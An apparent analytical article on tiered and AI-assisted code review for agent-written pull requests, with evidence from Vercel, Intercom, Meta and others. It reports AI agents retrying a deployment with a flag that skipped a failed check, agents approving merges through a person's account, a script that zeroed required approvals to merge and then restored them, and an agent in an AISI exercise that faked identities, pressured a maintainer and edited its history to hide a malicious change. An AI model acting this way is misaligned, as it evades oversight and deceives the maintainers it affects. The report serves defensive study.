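The rules for riskier files need more care. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the author can satisfy a rule that requires one person, so nobody else has to look, though a team can choose not to count the author. If a rule requires no people, a bot's change can merge without anyone seeing it. Claude can even approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the team requires a passing review.

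Mawer mainly objects to a starter policy in Anthropic's setup guide that lets almost any change merge with only its author's involvement once Claude's review passes. Claude Approvals always sends changes to a short list of files to a person, including changes to its own policy file and CODEOWNERS. The list omits GitHub's workflow folder and the files that give agents their instructions. Anthropic warns users not to assume that anything off the list is protected, but someone who copies the starter policy could easily miss the warning.

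GitHub is more cautious with Copilot. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request seems ready to approve, but that assessment doesn't count toward a merge. Administrators can turn on actual approvals and limit them to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels any approval Copilot has already given (GitHub). Without that rule, an agent could get a harmless version approved and then add harmful code.

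### What GitHub can enforce

A tier has no effect unless something blocks merges that don't meet its requirements. A CODEOWNERS file only triggers review requests to the people it lists. To make their approval mandatory, the team needs a ruleset, a group of repository settings that can require approvals or passing checks before a merge.

A team can easily set up a check that blocks nothing. Claude Approvals normally blocks a merge only after the team makes it a required check, and it starts in an observe mode that only reports what it would decide. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) introduced a rule that requests an AI review of each pull request without requiring any approval. Both settings are useful for trying out a reviewer, but a team could wrongly assume that either one blocks merges.

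According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access to a repository could previously dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. Rulesets can now limit this to named people, teams or apps. The limit matters more when agents have write access, because an agent trying to finish a task might dismiss a review that blocks it.

An author should not be able to use a pull request to loosen the rules that govern it. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, and GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the pull request's target branch. A proposed edit to either file therefore has no effect until it is merged.

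| Mechanism | What it can block | What it cannot block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path rule, with owner approval required | Merging a change to a listed file before an owner approves | Code that runs before the merge, or a risky change in an unlisted file |
| Ruleset | Merging without the required approvals and checks | Code that runs before the merge, or a flaw that the reviewers and checks miss |
| Deployment approval | A release or migration job, and its access to protected secrets | Jobs that don't use the protected environment |

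A deployment approval is the only one of the three that can stop a migration after the merge. The approver sees a job waiting to run and may not look at the code again, so the approval works best for deciding when to run the migration. For example, the shop could hold a slow migration until the middle of the night.

### One pull request under several policies

Suppose an agent on a developer's laptop opens a pull request from a branch in the shop's own repository. The pull request changes four files. The stylesheet makes the order date gray. The test helper creates sample customers before the tests start. The workflow edit changes the test job's token permission from `read` to `write` so the job can save a report in the repository. The migration drops a database column the agent believes nobody uses.

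The next table shows how each file would be classified on its own under Vercel's subjects and Cloudflare's sizes, and then what happens to the whole change. An edited line counts as two, one removed and one added. The last column shows what the file can do when it runs, which isn't a published tier.

| File | Lines | Vercel | Cloudflare | What it can do when it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
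| Stylesheet | 6 | LOW | Trivial | Change how pages look in customers' browsers |
| Test helper | 14 | LOW | Lite | Use everything open to the test job, before the merge |
| Workflow | 2 | Probably HIGH, as infrastructure | Trivial | Set the test job's rights, before the merge |
| Migration | 3 | HIGH, for data integrity | Trivial | Delete live data, at deployment |
| Whole pull request | 25 | HIGH | Lite | All of these |

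Sorting by size produces the oddest order. By Cloudflare's line count alone, the test helper would get a closer review than the migration, the only file here that can delete customers' data. However, Cloudflare may treat some of these paths as security-sensitive, and then the whole change would get a full review.

The other policies also disagree. cubic would refuse to approve the pull request if the shop had listed migrations, as cubic suggests. Copilot wouldn't approve it under GitHub's default settings. Intercom's agent might accept its size but object that it makes four unrelated changes. Under the starter policy that Mawer criticizes, the whole pull request could merge with no one but the author involved, because neither the workflow nor the migration is on the protected list.

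Vercel's subject categories agree with the last column on the stylesheet and the migration, but not on the test helper. Vercel counts tests as low risk, which is reasonable if the concern is mistakes that reach customers. But the helper runs as soon as the developer opens the pull request, and the edited workflow takes effect at the same time, so a hostile helper could alter the repository before anyone approves the change. Vercel's HIGH label would bring in a reviewer only after that first run.

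Sorting by subject and sorting by access also give different results for production code. A refactor of the shop's date formatter is LOW by subject, but the formatter runs with the same access as the rest of the server program. Sorting only by access would put the whole server program in the top tier, which wouldn't help a team decide what to read first. Subject is more useful there because it picks out the code where an ordinary mistake would do the most damage.

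Both approaches give the mixed pull request the tier of its riskiest file. GitHub merges all four files at once, so approving the gray date also approves dropping the column. If the tier depended on the majority of the files, an author could hide a migration among 40 stylesheets. Files can also be more dangerous together than separately, as the helper and the workflow are here.

The drawback is that a color change has to wait for someone who understands databases. The developer can avoid this by splitting the pull request, but then nobody may consider the workflow and the helper together. If the workflow edit merges first, Vercel's classifier would treat the helper as an ordinary test change, even though the job that runs it can now write to the repository. The reviewer of the workflow edit therefore has to consider every test that will later run under it.

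### Giving the code fewer rights instead

The main alternative to heavier review is to run the code with fewer permissions. For the test helper, an isolated test job protects against attacks better than review does, because the isolation takes effect before the merge.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after many approvals. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the 93% alone doesn't show carelessness. But when people approve almost everything, their approval is weak protection against the rare request they should refuse, which is a reason not to rely on more approvals.

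In auto mode, a classifier makes many of these decisions, and Anthropic sorts commands partly by what they can run. Commands that can only read or search files run without a check. Users can also allow other commands in advance, but auto mode drops any permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code, including permissions for package managers' "run" commands. Even a command to run the tests executes whatever code the project's files specify.

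Restricting code's permissions can replace review only when the code can do its job without the dangerous ones. The shop's migration has to run under an account that can drop columns, so somebody still needs to check that the column is unused and that a backup exists. Similarly, a release job needs permission to publish. For jobs like these, a team can limit who starts them and when, much as Amazon has required peer review for access to live systems since its Kiro incident.

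Restricting what code can access also doesn't help when the harm comes from errors in the code's output. A checkout page can charge the wrong price without any special access, so the shop needs good tests or careful review to catch that mistake.

Workflow files are a harder case because they set the permissions for CI jobs. Restricting the test job doesn't make a workflow change safe if the same pull request can remove the restriction. This is a good reason to require human approval for changes to workflow files, even where changes to tests need almost none. However, that approval only keeps the new permissions out of the shared code. To protect the first run as well, the team would need to hold the agent's CI jobs until a person approves them.

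Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Agents may also try to get around a restriction that stops them from finishing. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode blocks the retry. A deployment account without permission to skip the check would also have blocked it, with no need to assess the agent's intent.

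## Whether tiered review reduces risk

Only a few of the companies that publish their review tiers have also published the results. Most of their figures measure whether more goes wrong when a team stops reviewing changes that look safe. For tiers to reduce overall risk, reviewers would also have to catch more problems in the changes they still read, and there is much less evidence about that.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned code changes to review or no review. Every comparison so far has been between groups of changes that probably differed from the start.

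### Vercel's experiment

Vercel gives the fullest account. Its repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one. The company found that 52% of those approvals came with no comments and that reviewers had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes.

Vercel introduced its risk classifier in three phases. At first, the classifier labeled each pull request without affecting the merge, while the company spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. Next, Vercel's agent posted each label and the reasons for it as a comment so engineers could dispute the label. In the third phase, low-risk pull requests no longer needed a person's approval.

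Before starting, the company decided to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks of the live service a week, or if engineers turned against the idea. Setting limits in advance is good practice because it makes a bad result harder to explain away, but these were loose enough that reverts could have doubled without ending the experiment. The results stayed well within the limits, and the arrangement is now permanent.

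### Speed

The average time from "ready for review" to merge at Vercel fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Low-risk changes that skipped review merged in a median of half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for those that somebody reviewed anyway.

Other companies report similar gains. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* (Bates) describes a system at the messaging company Customer.io that approves over 60% of pull requests. Those now take a median of 33 minutes to merge, while the median for all pull requests used to be 3.5 hours. Changes it passes to people take about a day. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated review cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". No duration can fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

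All of these comparisons exaggerate the gain in speed, because simple changes were probably always quicker to review. But there is almost certainly some gain, because changes exempt from review don't have to wait for a reviewer.

The effect on riskier changes is more relevant to safety. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but reviewers with fewer easy changes to read would probably reach the hard ones sooner.

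Engineers at Vercel also began merging at times when fewer colleagues are around. The busiest period for merges moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and the weekend share rose by 6.3 percentage points. Vercel presents this as a benefit, since people can merge when they finish. Meta, however, holds back its riskiest changes on weekends because fewer engineers are available to fix a failure, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). This is less of a concern for Vercel's unreviewed changes, which are supposed to be the safe ones, but the concern grows if the classifier is wrong.

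### Reverts and rollbacks at Vercel

Vercel reports that its team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that got a review anyway. It concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

That is true, but an experiment with only two reverts could hardly have measured an effect of review. If review had no effect and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. That 19% is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they dismiss chance as the explanation.

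The result also allows for skipping review being somewhat worse. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, about one and a half times the rate it saw in the reviewed group. A randomized trial would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39%.

Vercel's engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they probably picked the ones they were less sure about. That would make the unreviewed changes look better than they should. Also, 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so Vercel was mostly comparing unreviewed changes with changes approved without comment. Careful review might have made more difference.

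There is better evidence that the sorting works. The low-risk changes had a combined revert rate of about 0.2%, compared with 1.7% for the whole repository before the experiment. Those figures come from different periods, but the large gap suggests that the label picks out changes the team rarely has to undo.

Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Vercel traced each one and found that none came from an automatically approved change. Vercel doesn't state how many weeks the count covers, but at 400 pull requests a week it was probably only a few, and a difference of about one rollback a week over that time could easily be chance. The baseline is also slightly unclear, since the limit of 7.2 was set at three times the baseline, which implies 2.4 a week, not 2.8.

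Only one of the rollbacks involved an incident. That change altered how the site redirected requests. The classifier had correctly labeled it high risk, but a human reviewer mistakenly approved it.

After the rollout, reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. This may be because people review more thoroughly when they have less to read, as Vercel believes, or because the high-risk label itself prompted them to mention security. Vercel doesn't report how many of the concerns turned out to be real flaws. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

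Vercel also has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells AI tools to developers, including the gateway that connects the classifier to its model.

### Intercom, Customer.io and Anthropic

Intercom's figures look much stronger. The company reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the code on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, which runs in customers' browsers, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%.

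However, these figures compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI approves about 19%. If those shares are typical of the period, people approved around four fifths of the AI-written changes behind the low revert rates, so the comparison is little evidence that AI approval is as good as human approval.

The human-written changes are also unusual. They make up less than 7% of the total and may include urgent repairs and awkward problems that engineers didn't want to give to an agent. Such changes would probably need reverting more often no matter who wrote them. The approval agent doesn't pass large changes, which also complicates the comparison because smaller changes are less likely to fail.

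Intercom tested AI approval in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. But with a true revert rate of 2%, 100 pull requests would still produce no reverts about 13% of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 pull requests were written and released without human involvement, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them.

Intercom also reports that downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This happened during a nine-month campaign to double the productivity of all of research and development, so AI approval is one of many possible causes. Management had announced that goal within the company and had reason to present the results as a success.

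At Customer.io, AI approved over 500 changes in three months without a production incident. Bates doesn't report how many incidents similar changes caused when people approved them. If routine changes almost never caused incidents before, the AI had few chances to approve a harmful one. Bates's article is also partly recruitment material, since it ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, though Customer.io doesn't sell the system.

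Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, though the reviews would still have missed roughly two thirds.

The estimate could be too high because Anthropic gives its review agents information about past incidents. Clinton doesn't say whether the company removed that information for this test. If it didn't, the agents may have recognized some of the bugs instead of finding them.

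Anthropic's reviewers now leave substantive comments on 54% of pull requests, up from 16%. The company requires them to write a proof that each finding is valid, which should reduce false alarms, although Clinton gives no figure for these. Anthropic sells AI review tools, so it benefits if readers trust them. Clinton cites Intercom's results as support, but Intercom is a customer that uses Claude to write its code, so its account isn't fully independent.

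### Meta's risk scores

Meta has published far more data than the other companies. Abreu and colleagues describe a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a severe incident. It uses the size of the change, the number of files touched, how well the author knows those files and whether they have been involved in earlier incidents.

Before this, Meta used experts' lists of risky paths to decide which changes to delay at busy times such as Black Friday. The lists needed constant updating and did not distinguish between correcting a comment and changing code in a risky folder.

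The table shows what share of past severe incidents two versions of the model would have caught if Meta had held back only the riskiest changes. For comparison, holding back 10% of changes at random would have caught about 10% of incidents.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by a statistical model | Incidents caught by a language model trained on past changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
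| 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

These results come from old data, and "caught" means only that the model would have held the change back. Someone would still have had to find the fault. The score had apparently improved by 2026. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

The last row shows that the half of changes the statistical model rated safer still caused about 15% of severe incidents. A team that stopped reviewing that half would have to catch those changes with other checks or accept the incidents.

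Besides the risk score and fixed checks, Meta's RADAR system uses an AI reviewer, and any change that fails goes to a person. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate.

Selection is a plausible explanation, although the numbers are too large for chance to be one. RADAR merges changes such as removing unused code or tidying formatting, which would cause few incidents even if nobody checked them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random and that other differences could explain the results.

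The counting method is also unclear. The rates use all the changes RADAR reviewed as the denominator, including more than 200,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those ever reached the shared code, the rates for merged changes would still be low, with a revert rate about half that of other changes and an incident rate about one thirty-first.

Meta relaxed its limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't reduce safety, but they report only combined rates for all the changes RADAR reviewed. A good test of the tiers would be to measure separately how often the newly qualifying changes caused incidents.

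Experts at Meta examined every production incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. None of the other companies reports a similar check. This evidence is weaker than a trial because the experts worked for Meta and were guessing what a colleague would have noticed.

Risk scores can also be used more cautiously. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, proposes a score that flags risky changes for human review and leaves the final decision to engineers. This may catch more faults, but it doesn't reduce the amount people have to read.

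### How carefully people review

How much a team loses by skipping human review depends on how much those reviews were catching, which older research suggests varies a lot. *SeRe* (2026) summarizes a study of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only 1% of review comments concerned security. In another study of 3,126 open-source projects, those with more thorough review had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers had little effect. If that holds for code written by agents, requiring a second approval may help less than having one person review the code thoroughly.

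Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the period.

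Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

Agarwal and colleagues, however, found that by early 2026 agents' changes had become much less likely to go entirely unreviewed. Both findings can be true, because more changes may get a review while each review gets less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked for it. Agents' changes seem to get more independent review than people's only if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and otherwise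 seem to get less.

Review counts can mislead in other ways. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents did most of the reviewing of AI-written pull requests that got any review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reviewer feedback or edits in 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans in open-source AI projects kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, but made fewer comments per thousand lines over time.

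An approval doesn't prove that a person was involved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied a London financial software startup where Manji was the technical lead. From October 3, 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decision and others rested on the agent's own judgment, but nobody recorded which were which.

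The agents at that company could also change the rules that governed them. On September 29, before the stricter period began, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings.

Manji's colleagues found some reviews useful. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. Both said review helped when they checked a change against something outside it, such as real data, and added little when they only read the changed lines. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two people who report to the author.

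Reviewers seem to spend longer on complex code when they are told that AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The participants spent up to 60% longer on complex code with the label, but their eye movements didn't suggest that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

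Developers who read an agent's code carefully before merging it may still approve the commands it runs earlier without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of developers (130 of 203) often approved at least one kind of agent action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which is not a significant difference.

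### What AI reviewers catch

If people read less of the code, more depends on AI reviewers. The best independent test of how well they find security flaws is *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 changes that projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL had merged. Nearly all of these changes had introduced a flaw, and a few were failed attempts to fix one.

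Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, and GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found around three quarters. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind can't fix that, because the models tend to miss the same difficult cases.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. Such a report might lead a developer to find the real flaw or to fix something else. Developers who read only the first item in each report would find fewer flaws than the headline rates suggest, because even with Grok 4.6 that item described the real flaw only about half the time.

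Specialized security tools didn't reliably help. OpenAI's tool found a share of flaws 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model found without it. Anthropic's tool increased the share by 7.7 points, but at about ten times the typical cost.

These results suggest that adding an AI reviewer would catch many flaws that currently get through. They don't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the sample contains only flaws that got through whatever review the projects had. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, and all nine projects were written in C, C++ or Rust.

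AI reviewers miss most of what people object to in the instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on 446 pull requests in which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best reviewer raised 3.9% of those concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%. The AI reviewers commented heavily on formatting and consistency, while people were more likely to point out that something was missing, out of date or untrue.

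The results for ordinary code would probably be less extreme, because no test can settle whether an instruction to an agent is a good idea. Still, the two studies suggest using AI reviewers to find flaws with a definite cause, which they do well, and relying on people to judge whether a change makes sense at all.

For ordinary defects, the evidence modestly supports using tiers. Teams can identify a large group of changes they rarely have to undo, and they probably lose little by dropping mandatory human approval for those, especially if most approvals came without comments. No company has shown that its tiers reduced the total number of defects.

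### Rare, severe harm

A planted backdoor or a leaked customer database can do more damage than thousands of ordinary bugs, but such harm may occur only once in many thousands of changes. If one low-risk change in 10,000 caused such harm, there would be about a 94% chance that none of Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes did.

The table gives the chance of seeing no case at all in the samples from three companies.

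| How often the harm occurs | 500 changes (Customer.io) | 671 changes (Vercel) | 331,720 changes (Meta) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 51% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 94% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 72% |

Vercel merges roughly 230 changes a week without human review. At that rate, it would need about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs in one change in 10,000.

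Meta's sample is large enough to reveal much rarer problems if somebody notices them. Teams revert a change when they see something wrong, but code that quietly copies customers' data may cause no errors. Anyone measuring reverts in the weeks before Freund found the xz backdoor would have counted the change that introduced it as a success.

Past rates also predict attacks poorly, because attackers can adapt to whatever a team stops reading. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that the way an author presents a change can bias AI security reviewers.

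People can be misled too, and in July 2026 an AI agent tried to mislead a real maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running Claude Mythos 5, proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

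The maintainer refused to approve it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, but it warned that the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, under conditions that don't match how companies release these models to the public. It has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, as well as tighter limits on internet access.

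The incident is a good argument for having a person review strangers' changes, as Vercel's policy already requires. It can't show how often such reviews succeed, because if another maintainer had approved a similar change without noticing anything wrong, there might be no incident to report. The refusal also depended on the maintainer paying attention, which a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may not do.

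The published results don't show whether tiers raise or lower the risk of rare, severe harm. A team also can't wait for its own revert rate to show this, because the first clear evidence might be the harm itself. The team has more reason to trust limits that still work when a reviewer misses something, such as keeping secrets out of test jobs.
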